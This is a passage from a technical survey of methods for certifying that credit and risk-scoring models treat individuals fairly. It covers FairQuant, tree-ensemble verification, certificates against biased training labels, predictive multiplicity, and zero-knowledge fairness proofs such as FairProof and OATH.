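A global proof fails if even one possible applicant breaks the attribute-flip condition. Kim and colleagues therefore built FairQuant, which calculates what share of possible applicants meet it.

The FairQuant paper explains the method with a small hiring network that uses an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and sex, so there are 30 combinations of score and experience to check for both sexes. FairQuant first runs two ranges through the network, one for all the women and one for all the men. At each neuron it keeps formulas in terms of the original inputs, rather than just the highest and lowest values, which avoids much of the widening of the ranges. The women's outputs lie between −0.2 and 2.64 and the men's between −0.8 and 2.37. Both ranges include the cut-off of zero, so they don't show whether changing an applicant's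 sex would change the decision.

FairQuant then splits the applicants by the input that most influences the output, here the interview score. For scores of 4 or 5, the outputs are at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men. The network would therefore hire them all, which certifies 12 of the 30 combinations. The rest need further splits. A score of 3 is also safe, which certifies another six. The program stops splitting a group after 20 rounds, or earlier if it finds someone in the group whose decision flips. Either way, it leaves the whole group uncertified, so the certified share can be too low but never too high.

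On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, Kim and colleagues tested five networks:

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Certified share of possible files | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75.3% | 58.4% | 6.8 seconds |
| 10 | 70.7% | 99.7% | 0.3 seconds |
| 50 | 72.7% | 32.7% | 9.7 seconds |
| 100 | 74.7% | 42.2% | 31.7 seconds |
| 124 | 69.3% | 99.8% | 1.2 seconds |

An earlier tool, Fairify, certified nothing in three of these networks, and about 3% and 99% in the other two. But the two networks with almost complete certificates are also the least accurate. A lender that approved everyone in the German file would be right 70% of the time, so these two networks may pass because they barely distinguish between applicants.

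The shares are also percentages of possible files rather than of real applicants. The network with nine neurons can receive more than 435 trillion different files, while the German data contain 1,000 loans. If real applicants are concentrated in the uncertified part, the share who have a certificate could be much lower than 58%. Kim and colleagues note that the method could weight files by how common they are. A lender can check whether a single applicant's file is in one of the certified groups.

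FairQuant found files whose decision flipped when the protected attribute changed in all 32 networks Kim and colleagues tested, including those that predict reoffending. A neural network that includes the protected attribute is therefore unlikely to meet the condition for every possible applicant unless someone designs it to.

### Tree ensembles

Many lenders have tabular data, on which ensembles of decision trees often predict better than neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 300, and ends in a number. The ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees and converts the total into a probability. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, give an example with three trees that predict loan eligibility from income, race and age. Applicants under 50 with an income from 300 to 600 and either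 of two racial codes follow the same branches, so they all get a probability of 0.91.

The trees divide all possible files into boxes in which everyone gets the same prediction. The example has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of branches. A solver looks for two boxes with different decisions where someone would move from one to the other if their protected attribute changed, perhaps along with slight changes to other inputs. The program measures the part of the first box where this can happen, then repeats the search until no pairs are left. It starts with the largest boxes and keeps a lower and an upper limit, so the lender can stop it early.

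On German Credit, Zhao and colleagues tested an ensemble of 50 trees, each with at most three levels of questions. The exact share of possible files that pass the flip condition was 99.96% for age and 97.81% for sex, and the two calculations took 27 and 31 seconds. When they also let each numerical input vary by up to a tenth of its range, the calculations took 87 and 114 seconds. More trees did not noticeably improve accuracy on their data, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially, so larger models may be impractical to check.

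The German results also show how much an ordinary audit can miss. Only 0.04% of possible files fail the condition for age. The best of four existing testing programs found 1,930 of them in an hour. After locating the boxes, Zhao and colleagues could generate almost a million such files in 32 seconds.

### Certifying the average likely applicant

Wicker and colleagues object that a global certificate has to cover absurd cases, such as a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. Covering such cases makes the proof harder and can force the lender to accept a less accurate model to account for applicants who don't exist. They propose a certificate that covers only populations resembling the observed one.

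For each applicant in a sample, they calculate the largest difference in probability between her and any similar person. They then prove a limit on the average of these differences, both for the sample and for every population close to it in Wasserstein (earthmover) distance. A lender that trained its model in California could use this to check whether the guarantee still holds for applicants in other states.

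On the census income data, they proved that the average was at most 0.042 for a network trained to meet the condition, but its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network. Their most demanding training method took less than an hour on a laptop for networks of up to 4,096 neurons. When another group tested the method on German Credit, accuracy was about 70.5%, five points below ordinary training (Zhang and Sun, 2025, *Correct-By-Construction*).

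An average can't prove that one person's decision was independent of race or sex. An average difference of 0.042 could arise if 958 of 1,000 applicants had no difference and the other 42 had the largest possible one. A refused applicant would still need a local certificate to find out whether she is one of the 42. The billionaire objection also has a weakness, because a file that looks absurd to the lender may belong to a real person, such as a recent immigrant with a high income and no credit history.

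### Building the condition into training

Zhang and Sun try to avoid checking the finished model. They start with a network whose weights are random and almost zero, and use Fairify to prove that it meets the attribute-flip condition for every possible file. This is fairly easy because the network has not yet learned anything. The proof took 2.3 minutes for the credit network, with its 124 hidden neurons.

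They then randomly change the sex, age or race in some people's records and train the network on the result. They calculate how often to do this so that, on average, the weight updates give the protected attribute no influence on the decision. The method added only 2% to the training time on census data, and they also ran it on a network with 8.4 million parameters.

Zhang and Sun's central theorem shows only that the network is "expected to be" fair after each update. They describe the result as a formal guarantee for every possible input, which is stronger than what the theorem shows. The argument also relies on small updates and large samples, so a particular training run could depart from the fairness condition. They tested the finished networks on held-out records but did not verify them for all possible inputs. In those tests, changing the protected attribute never changed a decision,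 whereas with ordinary training, changing the recorded sex changed 13% of the credit decisions.

The credit results show little about how much accuracy the method loses. The fair network's accuracy was 75.55% before training and 75.5% or 75.0% afterwards, depending on the protected attribute. Ordinary training also reached only 75.5%, so this small dataset can't show whether the fair network learned anything useful about credit risk. The fair network clearly learned from the COMPAS data, improving from 55.6% to 67.75%, but ordinary training reached 72.5%.

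Zhang and Sun did not compare their method with deleting the protected attribute, which meets the flip condition with certainty. It therefore isn't clear what the method would add for a lender that is free to delete the attribute.

### Small certificates near the cut-off

An applicant close to the cut-off always gets a small certificate. On the toy scorecard, an applicant with an income of 0.7 and a debt of 0.2 scores 0.56 in the majority and 0.26 in the minority. The lender approves her either way, but her certificate is 0.01. If the lender deletes the race term, she scores 0.26 in both groups and her certificate is still 0.01. The certificate's size therefore doesn't show whether the lender treats the people around her differently because of race.

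This is a serious problem, because a small amount of discrimination could change the decision only for people near the cut-off. One reply is that the certificate should be small, since a slightly lower income would change the decision on a minority applicant. The lender can also give her the exact result for her file, which doesn't depend on how close she is to the cut-off. In this case, she would still be approved if only A changed.

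A more informative claim would be that each of her neighbours gets the same decision in either group, even if decisions differ between neighbours. The scorecard without the race term meets this condition everywhere, but the original fails it for someone with income 0.68 and debt 0.2, who scores 0.548 in the majority and 0.248 in the minority. FairQuant checks such conditions, but it needs many splits near the cut-off and may still leave some files there undecided.

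Zhao and colleagues use a definition that leaves out people about whom the model is unsure. In one test, they counted only files where the model was more than 70% confident, reasoning that organisations often don't act on less certain predictions. The checks on German Credit then ran about five times faster. But a lender still has to decide about the people left out, and if it passes their files to a loan officer, the officer's judgment can bring back the bias that the certificate was meant to exclude.

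The definition also assumes a cut-off of 50%. If a lender refuses people at a 15% chance of default, a 16% chance would count as a confident prediction of repayment, although it is just past the lender's cut-off. The lender would have to measure confidence by the distance from 15% instead.

### Passing the test through a proxy

The earlier model that used postcode in place of group membership would get a global certificate for the attribute-flip condition, and every person it refused would get a local certificate.

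Benussi and colleagues reply that the similarity metric can account for proxies. In one version, they train a simple model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs, then define the metric to ignore the combination of inputs that best predicts that attribute. In the postcode example, postcode is the only input that predicts group membership. Two people with the same score would count as identical even if one lives in the north and the other in the south, so a lender that approved only the northerner would fail the test.

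In their experiments, every network trained without the protected inputs could give two fairly similar people probabilities more than 50 points apart, enough to put them on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off. Training against the metric made the certified difference far smaller.

The metric can also remove too much or too little information. If income is the best predictor of sex, the metric will treat people with very different incomes as similar, and a lender could meet the condition only by ignoring much of what it knows about their ability to repay. But a simple linear model can miss a proxy that depends on an unusual combination of inputs. The certificate doesn't rule out either problem, because it proves only that the network satisfies the metric.

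Meeting the metric doesn't make the groups' error rates equal either. On the German file, the measured gap in error rates between groups was 38 percentage points for the ordinary network and 30 points after fair training, although the certified difference had almost disappeared. (The codes for sex in that file are unreliable, so neither gap should be taken as a measure of discrimination against women.)

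### Certified and wrong

A lender can certify that a model's decisions don't depend on race or sex even when those decisions are bad. If the model refuses everyone, each applicant gets the largest possible certificate. A model that ignores race can still misjudge reliable borrowers.

Wicker and colleagues accept this limit and write that individual fairness alone isn't a complete evaluation. Defenders of the certificate can still argue that it rules out one specific wrong, and that the lender can test accuracy and group error rates separately. Vidal and Ferry suggest that the lender can also look among equally accurate models for one it can certify. The German results suggest that reviewers should also ask for the model's balanced accuracy, because a model that approves almost everyone can look accurate when most borrowers repay.

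A certificate that covers nearby files also gives some protection against mistakes in the applicant's own file. The applicant with an average income and a debt of 0.5 has a certificate of 0.35, so the lender would have refused her even if her recorded income were almost 0.35 of a standard deviation too low, whichever group she belonged to. If she finds a larger mistake, the certificate doesn't cover it, and the lender has to run the model again. The certificate also doesn't protect her against errors in the training data, because they affect the model rather than her file. Some certificates do allow for wrong training labels, as the next section explains.

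## Can a decision be proved fair when the training data was biased?

Suppose a lender trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions. It suspects that the officers wrongly refused some people, but it doesn't know which. The model then refuses a woman. The certificates in the previous section take the model as given, so they can't show whether a model trained on correct records would have approved her. Another kind of certificate can prove that if up to n labels in the training data were wrong, correcting them would not change her decision, whichever ones they were.

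Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, call this label-flipping fairness. Let T be the lender's records, x the woman's file, and M the model trained on T. The decision M(x) meets the condition if

M′(x) = M(x) for every T′ that differs from T in at most n labels

where M′ is the model the lender would get by training on T′ instead. The earlier definitions compared similar people, whereas this one compares similar datasets.

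The lender can't try every T′. With two possible labels, the number of corrected datasets is the number of ways to choose 1 record, plus the number of ways to choose 2, and so on up to n. For the 1,000 loans in German Credit and n = 10, that is about 2.7 × 10^23. Training a million models a second, the lender would need more than 8 billion years. For the 30,000 card holders in the Taiwan data and n = 50, the number of corrected datasets has 160 digits.

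### A vote among similar applicants

Li and colleagues found a shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which find the K past applicants whose files are most similar to the new applicant's and assign the majority label. Lenders more often use logistic regression, but nearest neighbours are easier to analyse because correcting a label doesn't change how similar the files are.

Suppose K is 11, and the officers approved 8 of the 11 people most like the applicant and refused 3, so the classifier approves her. Correcting a wrong approval changes it to a refusal, which shrinks the margin by two. If 2 of the approvals were mistakes, the corrected vote is 6 to 5 and she still gets the loan, but if 3 were mistakes, it is 5 to 6 and she doesn't. Her approval therefore has a certificate for n = 2 but not for n = 3. The same test works for a refusal, with the sides swapped.

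The lender may also want the certificate to cover people whose files differ slightly from hers, or who belong to another group. These people may not have the same nearest neighbours as her. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the shortest and longest possible distances between each past applicant and anyone the certificate would cover. If a past applicant differs from her by 0.3 in income and 0.4 in debt, the distance is 0.5. If her income and debt can each change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the distance lies between √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36 and √(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.64.

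The method then collects every past applicant who could be among the K nearest. It excludes someone only if K others are certain to be nearer. Suppose this leaves 12 people, of whom the officers approved 8 and refused 4. In the worst case, all 4 refusals are among the 11 voters, so the vote starts at 7 to 4. One wrong label makes it 6 to 5 and two make it 5 to 6, so the certificate now covers only n = 1.

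Wrong labels can also affect which K the lender chooses. A lender usually chooses K by hiding part of its records, predicting them from the rest, and keeping the value that gives the fewest errors. Li and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest error rate that each value could have after n corrections. If K = 11 could have an error rate of 10% to 20%, K = 5 one of 10% to 30%, and K = 3 one of 30% to 40%, then K = 3 can't be the best choice, but either of the others might be. The applicant gets her certificate only if the decision passes the vote test for every remaining value.

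### What they could certify

Li and colleagues tested the method on the two public credit files, with sex as the protected attribute, and on the COMPAS data, with race. In the last row, each numerical input could also vary by 1% of its range. Every average time was five seconds or less per person.

| | German Credit | Taiwan default | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 | 30,000 | 10,500 |
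| Wrong labels allowed (n) | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Certified against wrong labels | 48.0% | 83.2% | 95.0% |
| Also if the protected attribute changes | 44.0% | 73.3% | 62.4% |
| Also if other inputs change slightly | 43.0% | 64.4% | 56.4% |

The drop from 95.0% to 62.4% on COMPAS occurs because the classifier uses race when it measures how similar two people are. A lender could leave the protected attribute out of the distance calculation, and its classifier would then pass that part of the test automatically.

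The high percentages apply when very few labels are wrong: 1 in 100 for German Credit, 1 in 600 for Taiwan and about 1 in 1,000 for COMPAS. In the earlier two-group example, the officers wrongly refused 200 of 2,000 applicants, or 1 in 10. ProPublica's reporters found that nearly 4% of the Broward County records they checked belonged to the wrong person. If a quarter of such mismatches changed the label, about 1% of the labels would be wrong, ten times as many as the COMPAS certificates allow.

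A decision without a certificate may still be stable. Li and colleagues could try every possible correction on a file of 52 salaries with at most one wrong label. Half of the predictions never changed, but their method certified only a third. On a file of 649 students, 70.8% of the predictions were stable and the method certified 60.0%. One source of the shortfall is how the method handles the choice of K. When it calculates error rates, it allows all n corrections separately for each hidden record, although the lender's data contain only n wrong labels in total. It therefore keeps values of K that no real correction would lead to.

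Certificates can also be more common in a group for the wrong reason. On COMPAS, with both race and sex protected, every white woman in the test got one, compared with 54.4% of people overall. Li and colleagues suggest that people in small groups have few close neighbours, so the neighbours who vote on their cases are spread over a larger distance, and a slight change to the file rarely changes which neighbours vote. If so, white women get certificates partly because the neighbours who vote on their cases aren't much like them.

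### Which labels might be wrong?

The discussion so far has assumed that any label could be wrong. A lender usually suspects something more specific, such as that loan officers refused too many women. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) lets the user specify such a suspicion as wrong labels, missing records or fake records, and limit it to one group.

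The method runs the procedure for building a decision tree once, using ranges instead of single numbers. In one hiring example, an employer accepted 4 of the 5 past candidates who scored above 3 on a test, or 0.8. If the employer wrongly rejected one Black candidate, who might be the fifth person in this group, the correct share is between 0.8 and 1. The whole range is above half, so the tree accepts a new candidate with a score of 7 either way. Wrong labels can also change which question should come first in the tree, so the method keeps every question that might be best and checks the candidate's result under each.

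On COMPAS, the results for the decision tree were worse than those for nearest neighbours, though the two studies prepared the data differently. The tree had a single split and was right 64% of the time. Meyer and colleagues certified 71.5% of its predictions when 0.1% of the labels could be wrong. The share fell to 20.6% when 0.4% could be wrong, and to 3.0% at 1%.

At 0.4%, they certified half of the predictions about white women and none of those about Black people. They attribute this to the tree's question separating reoffenders from others less cleanly among Black defendants, so that fewer label changes are needed to change a prediction. When they altered labels at random, more predictions about Black people changed, so the gap isn't only due to a weakness of the proof.

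The gap between the groups' certification rates depends heavily on which labels the user suspects are wrong. If the user assumes that the only wrong labels belong to Black people recorded as reoffenders, because police arrested too many of them, the method certified around 50% of predictions for each group at a bias level of 0.4%. From 1.1% upwards, it certified 32.9% of predictions about white people and none about Black people. If the user instead assumes that the wrong labels belong to white people whom police failed to arrest, the gap almost vanished, and predictions about Black men became the easiest to certify. Both assumptions describe unequal policing, and the arrest records can't show which is right. Someone has to choose between them before the proof begins, much as someone has to choose a similarity metric.

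Missing records are a bigger problem for lenders. Meyer and colleagues certified about 9% of predictions when up to 1% of the COMPAS records could be missing. LendingClub's 2012 repayment data have no outcomes for refused applicants, who outnumbered borrowers by more than six to one, and that is far more missing data than any certificate of this kind covers.

### An exact answer for linear models

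*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), treats the training data as one of many datasets the lender could have collected in a slightly different world. They call this dataset multiplicity. For linear models, they can calculate exactly how much wrong labels could change one person's result.

Write each past approval as 1 and each refusal as −1. If the lender fits the model by least squares, the new applicant's score is

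score = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + z_N y_N

Here the y's are the past labels, and each z measures how strongly its label affects the decision about her. The z's depend on her file and the past applicants' files but not on the labels, so correcting a label doesn't change them. The lender can therefore find the worst case by sorting the labels by how much each supports the decision and correcting them in that order, up to n.

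For example, suppose a score above 0 means approval and the applicant scores 0.10. The four labels that help her most contribute 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.01, and reversing a label subtracts twice its contribution. Reversing the first three lowers her score to 0.01, so she is still approved, but reversing the fourth as well lowers it to −0.01, and she is denied. Her approval can therefore be certified for n = 3, and the lender knows that it can't be for n = 4.

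Meyer and colleagues applied this to US mortgage data, where the label is whether the lender approved the loan.

| Share of labels that could be wrong | Decisions that cannot change |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9% |
| 0.25% | 88.1% |
| 0.5% | 79.4% |
| 1% | 61.3% |
| 2% | 33.7% |
| 4% | 5.2% |
| 6% | 0% |

If 1% of the labels are wrong, 38.7% of the decisions could each be reversed by some set of corrections, though no single set would reverse them all.

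Whether 1% is a high or low share of wrong labels depends on what counts as wrong. Bhutta and colleagues could not explain 2 percentage points of the gap between refusals of Black and white applicants. If a tenth of a lender's applicants are Black and it wrongly refused 2% of them, only 0.2% of its labels are wrong, and roughly nine in ten decisions would be safe. But if the lender also counts refusals under a rule unrelated to repayment as wrong, the share could easily pass 6%, and no decisions would be safe.

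A lender that sets interest rates needs more than a yes or no. Meyer and colleagues also calculate ranges of possible predictions, as does *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024), which considers every model a lender could train on the possible versions of an uncertain dataset. If an applicant's predicted risk could be anywhere from 5% to 12%, the break-even formula from the first section gives an interest rate of about 9.5% to 18%.

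### Models closer to those lenders use

A least-squares model resembles a traditional scorecard, but it isn't logistic regression, and many lenders also use boosted trees or neural networks. Boosted trees seem to have no comparable certificate. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) measured the effect of label noise and found that the trees increasingly reproduce the wrong labels as training continues. Stopping training early helps, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the decision for a particular applicant.

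*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier exact method for neural networks could handle only a few hundred training records. The paper makes the method fast enough for tens of thousands by using the fact that an extremely wide network behaves like a simpler model. If training also restrains the model strongly enough, each past label has a fixed influence on the new prediction, as in the linear case, and sorting can again find the worst corrections.

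On a standard set of photographs, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify some correct predictions even with 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training data. They did not test credit data. The proof is exact only for an infinitely wide network, which real networks approximate more closely as they get wider.

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, instead look for a few labels whose correction would reverse a decision. They rank the training records by their likely influence on the applicant's decision, change the labels at the top of the list, retrain the network and check whether the decision changes. On German Credit, they tested 182 people and changed one label at a time, choosing among 48 to 267 records for each person. A single change reversed the decision for 38 of them, about one in five. On the Taiwan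 data, where they changed up to 0.1% of the labels, they found a reversal for 18 of 200 people.

The search gives the lender evidence when it succeeds, but the lender learns little from a failure, because the search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible corrections. The count of 18 people is therefore a minimum, and the other 182 do not have certificates.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

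Even if every label is right, a loan decision can depend on which model the lender picked, because another model that predicts just as well might have approved the applicant. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with four simple models, in an example that could apply to lending. Suppose there are 100 applicants, 25 of each of four types, and a linear model can use only two facts about them.

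| Existing credit | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Default | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Car loan only | Repay | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Credit card only | Repay | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Both | Default | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model classifies 75 of the 100 people correctly, and no linear model does better. Any two of the four models give different decisions for 50 people, and no person gets the same decision from all four. Marx and colleagues call the 50% figure discrepancy and the 100% figure ambiguity. They also prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the chosen model's error rate plus whatever loss of accuracy the lender will tolerate, so the limit is lower for a more accurate model. Here the limit is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, which the example reaches.

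On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that 1% margin gave a different prediction from the best model.

These figures come from a deliberate search for the rival that disagrees most. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often ordinary rivals disagree. They drew 100 random samples from the COMPAS training data and fitted a logistic regression to each. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split over another. Cooper and colleagues summarise such results by self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree about a person. It is 1 for the first person and about 0.5 when the models split evenly. If 90 models refuse an applicant and 10 approve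 her, it is 0.82.

With random forests, which combine many decision trees, nearly a quarter of the people in the COMPAS test had a self-consistency of about 0.5, meaning that their predictions were close to a coin toss. Yet the average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small. The severity of the problem varies with the data and the models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that many equally good models can still make largely the same predictions, so the worst case may greatly exaggerate the disagreement.

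Retraining is a much easier check than a certificate, and a lender could do it with any kind of model. But it can't reveal label bias, because all the models learn from the same labels. In the two-group example, a hundred models given each applicant's group and score would agree almost perfectly in wrongly refusing Group B applicants with a 3 or a 4.

Even one fixed model can be inconsistent if its input is text. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested how language models respond to complaints about financial companies. He had each of 1,000 complaints rewritten in 36 styles suggesting different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a third system called Jev then decided what the customer should get.

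No two groups differed by more than half a percentage point in how often they were awarded money. But two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed a fact by mistake, though in a check on a smaller set of complaints, removing the suspect ones made little difference. Putting every complaint into one standard style reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social status, but did not make individual decisions detectably more stable. These were complaints, not loan applications, but a lender that used such a model to read applicants' letters could pass a test of group fairness and still decide differently on two versions of the same letter.

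### Is a fragile decision unfair?

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that an applicant has grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Marx and colleagues think applicants in this position should have a say in which model the lender picks.

However, some decisions have to be fragile. Meyer and colleagues observe that if no change to the data could affect anyone, the model would not be learning from the data. A fragile decision also isn't necessarily wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medical predictions, stresses that disagreement between models shows only that a result could have been different. The applicant whose neighbours voted 6 to 5 may really be a borderline case.

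According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, Creel and Hellman accept that a decision can be arbitrary without being a serious wrong, as long as the person doesn't get the same arbitrary outcome everywhere. On this view, one bank's fragile refusal matters little if the next bank uses different data, but much more if both rely on the same credit bureau.

Worst-case results can be too pessimistic when labels are wrong at random, but errors caused by prejudice aren't random. If 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random, the chance that they include 3 of the 8 approvals in the nearest-neighbour example is about 4 in 100,000, so the missing certificate for n = 3 would not be a concern. In the two-group example, however, every wrong label belonged to someone in Group B with a score of 3 or 4. For an applicant like them, most of the errors would be among her neighbours, as the worst case assumes.

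So fragility alone seems a weak reason to call a decision unfair, but it becomes a strong one when the suspected errors all run in the same direction. If the lender has reason to think its officers refused too many people in Group B, the only likely corrections to the labels would change refusals to approvals. A fragile refusal of someone in Group B then depends on labels the lender doubts, though a fragile approval may not be in doubt.

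When a case is uncertain, Meyer and colleagues suggest withholding the automated decision or giving the applicant the best result in her range. But a lender can't approve everyone whose case is uncertain, and it can't easily send them all to a loan officer. With 1% of labels in doubt, loan officers would have to review 387 of every 1,000 mortgage applications, using the same kind of judgement that produced the doubtful labels.

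An easier step is to check the old files. The linear method and the search by Kim, Mitchell and Wang both identify the records a decision depends on. If the woman was refused because 8 of her 11 nearest neighbours were, the lender can reread those 8 files. If it finds that officers had no good reason to refuse 3 of those applicants, the vote becomes 6 to 5 in her favour.

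## Can an applicant check a fairness proof without seeing the model?

A lender can tell a refused applicant that it has certified its decision as fair, but she has no reason to believe it. The lender keeps its model secret, as the makers of COMPAS did, so she can't repeat the calculation. The lender could have made up the certificate, or it could have certified a fair model and then used a different one to score her, which *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) calls model swapping. The paper describes a system that combines two cryptographic tools to let the applicant check the certificate, and the model behind it, without seeing the model's weights.

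### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment lets the lender fix its model without revealing it. Before scoring anyone, the lender puts the model's weights and a long random number through a public formula and publishes the result, a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights, and the lender can't find other weights that fit the same string. The random number prevents a competitor from guessing simple weights, such as 0.6 and −0.8, and checking whether they produce the string.

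If two applicants' proofs match the same string, the same model scored them both. This check works only if the string is public, because a lender that sent each applicant a private string could still use a different model for each. The lender also has to publish a new string whenever it retrains the model, so applicants would need a dated public list of strings. Yadav and colleagues treat the practical side of commitments as out of scope.

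A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. In a common illustration, someone wants to convince a red-green colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different colours. The friend holds the balls behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anyone who sees the colours can tell whether he swapped them, but a bluffer has to guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After enough correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

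For a loan, the lender proves that a calculation with the committed weights gives a certain result. It writes the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications and proves that every step is right. The lender sends the proof as a file, and a program on the applicant's computer accepts or rejects it without any further exchange. If the lender lies, the proof has only a negligible chance of being accepted.

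### From the lender's commitment to the applicant's check

FairProof's certificate is a distance, like the ones on the toy scorecard. The lender uses the reduction to robustness described earlier to compute a distance for each value of the protected attribute, then takes the smallest as the certificate.

The common kind of neural network described earlier divides all possible files into regions with flat boundaries and uses a different scoring formula in each. Crossing most boundaries changes only the formula, but crossing some also changes the decision.

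Yadav and colleagues adapt a 2019 method called GeoCert to find the nearest wall where the decision changes. The method starts in the region that contains the applicant's file and lists the distance to each wall. It then crosses the nearest wall, adds the next region's walls to the list, and repeats. Suppose the first region has walls at distances of 0.2 and 0.5, and neither changes the decision. The search crosses the wall at 0.2 and finds one at 0.3 that changes the decision. It stops there with a certificate of 0.3, because every wall still on the list is further away.

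Measuring the exact distance to a wall requires an optimisation program, which would be very expensive to prove. Yadav and colleagues instead use the distance to the whole flat surface that the wall is part of:

distance = |b − a·x| / ‖a‖

Here x is the applicant's file, a·x = b is the equation of the surface, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Suppose an applicant has income 0 and debt 0, and a wall runs along the line where income is 0.3, but only for debts between 0.4 and 1. The nearest point on the wall is 0.5 away, but the method uses the distance to the line, which is 0.3. The certificate can therefore be smaller than the distance to the wall, but never larger.

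The lender does part of the work before anyone applies. It publishes the commitment, finds a sample point in every region and on every wall, and prepares the proofs that don't depend on a particular applicant. When someone applies, it proves that:

- the search started in the region that contains her file, and this region belongs to the committed network;
- each distance is correct;
- each new region is directly behind the wall that the search crossed;
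- the search always chose the nearest remaining wall;
- it stopped at a wall where approval and refusal have equal scores.

Without the fourth proof, for example, a lender could skip a nearby wall and claim a larger certificate. The lender also proves that it reported the smallest distance and that the committed model made the decision. The applicant receives the decision, the certificate and the proof, and checks them against the public string. She also learns how many walls the search processed, which reveals a little about the model.

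The procedure printed in the paper takes the smallest distance across the values of the protected attribute, but it doesn't check that the decision is the same for each value. On the toy scorecard, the applicant with income 1 and debt 0.5 is 0.25 above the cut-off as a majority member and 0.05 below it as a minority member. The procedure would give her a certificate of 0.05, even though the decision on her loan depends on her group. The lender could fix this by also proving what the model decides for each value, which would add little work.

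### What a proof costs

Yadav and colleagues tested neural networks with two hidden layers on three public datasets. The protected attribute was foreign-worker status in German Credit, and sex in the Taiwan credit card data and the US census income data. The times are averages over 100 people, without parallel processing.

| Data | Neurons in each hidden layer | Proving time per decision | Walls processed |
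|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 and 4 | 1.17 minutes | 13 |
| German Credit | 4 and 2 | 4.90 minutes | 40 |
| Taiwan default | 2 and 4 | 2.08 minutes | 25 |
| Taiwan default | 4 and 2 | 3.52 minutes | 28 |
| Census income | 4 and 2 | 3.94 minutes | 41 |
| Census income | 8 and 2 | 3.94 minutes | 38 |

The paper's introduction gives 1.17 minutes as the time to generate a proof for German Credit, the fastest of the six results. The proof is 43.5 KB, smaller than most photographs, and the applicant can check it within seconds. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 decisions would take about 20 hours without parallel processing, which a bank could easily manage. A bigger problem is that even the largest network tested has only ten hidden neurons.

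Yadav and colleagues also tested whether certificates are larger for fairer models. Earlier research had linked overfitting to unfairness, so they trained some networks with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and others without it. The networks with weight decay had larger certificates. But weight decay can also simplify the decision boundary and leave most applicants further from it, even if the protected attribute has no influence. The test therefore doesn't show that a larger certificate means less discrimination.

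### Proofs about groups

Other systems let a lender prove group fairness to an auditor. Confidential-PROFITT, which Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2023, covers decision trees and random forests. The lender commits to its model and training data, then proves that approval rates or error rates in those data differ between groups by no more than a set limit. The auditor must assume that the lender committed to its real training data.

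*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) extends the check to real applicants. The lender first proves to an auditor that its model meets a group fairness measure on a test dataset. Once the model is in use, the auditor receives commitments to applicants' files and the decisions they were given. The auditor later selects a sample, and the lender proves that the certified model made those decisions and that the gap between groups is within the limit.

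With OATH, the applicant waits 0.23 seconds, compared with about four minutes for FairProof on a network with 130 parameters, because the lender does the more computationally demanding proofs later. Those take less than ten seconds per application, even for a network with 42.5 million parameters. But OATH gives the applicant no proof about her own case.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) shows that passing an audit on known data does not necessarily predict how a model behaves in use. According to the paper, FairProof avoids this weakness because each certificate concerns the applicant's own file and needs no test dataset. However, the lender produces these certificates only when people apply, so they provide no guarantee before the model goes into use. A regulator deciding whether to allow a launch would need other evidence.

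### Faster systems

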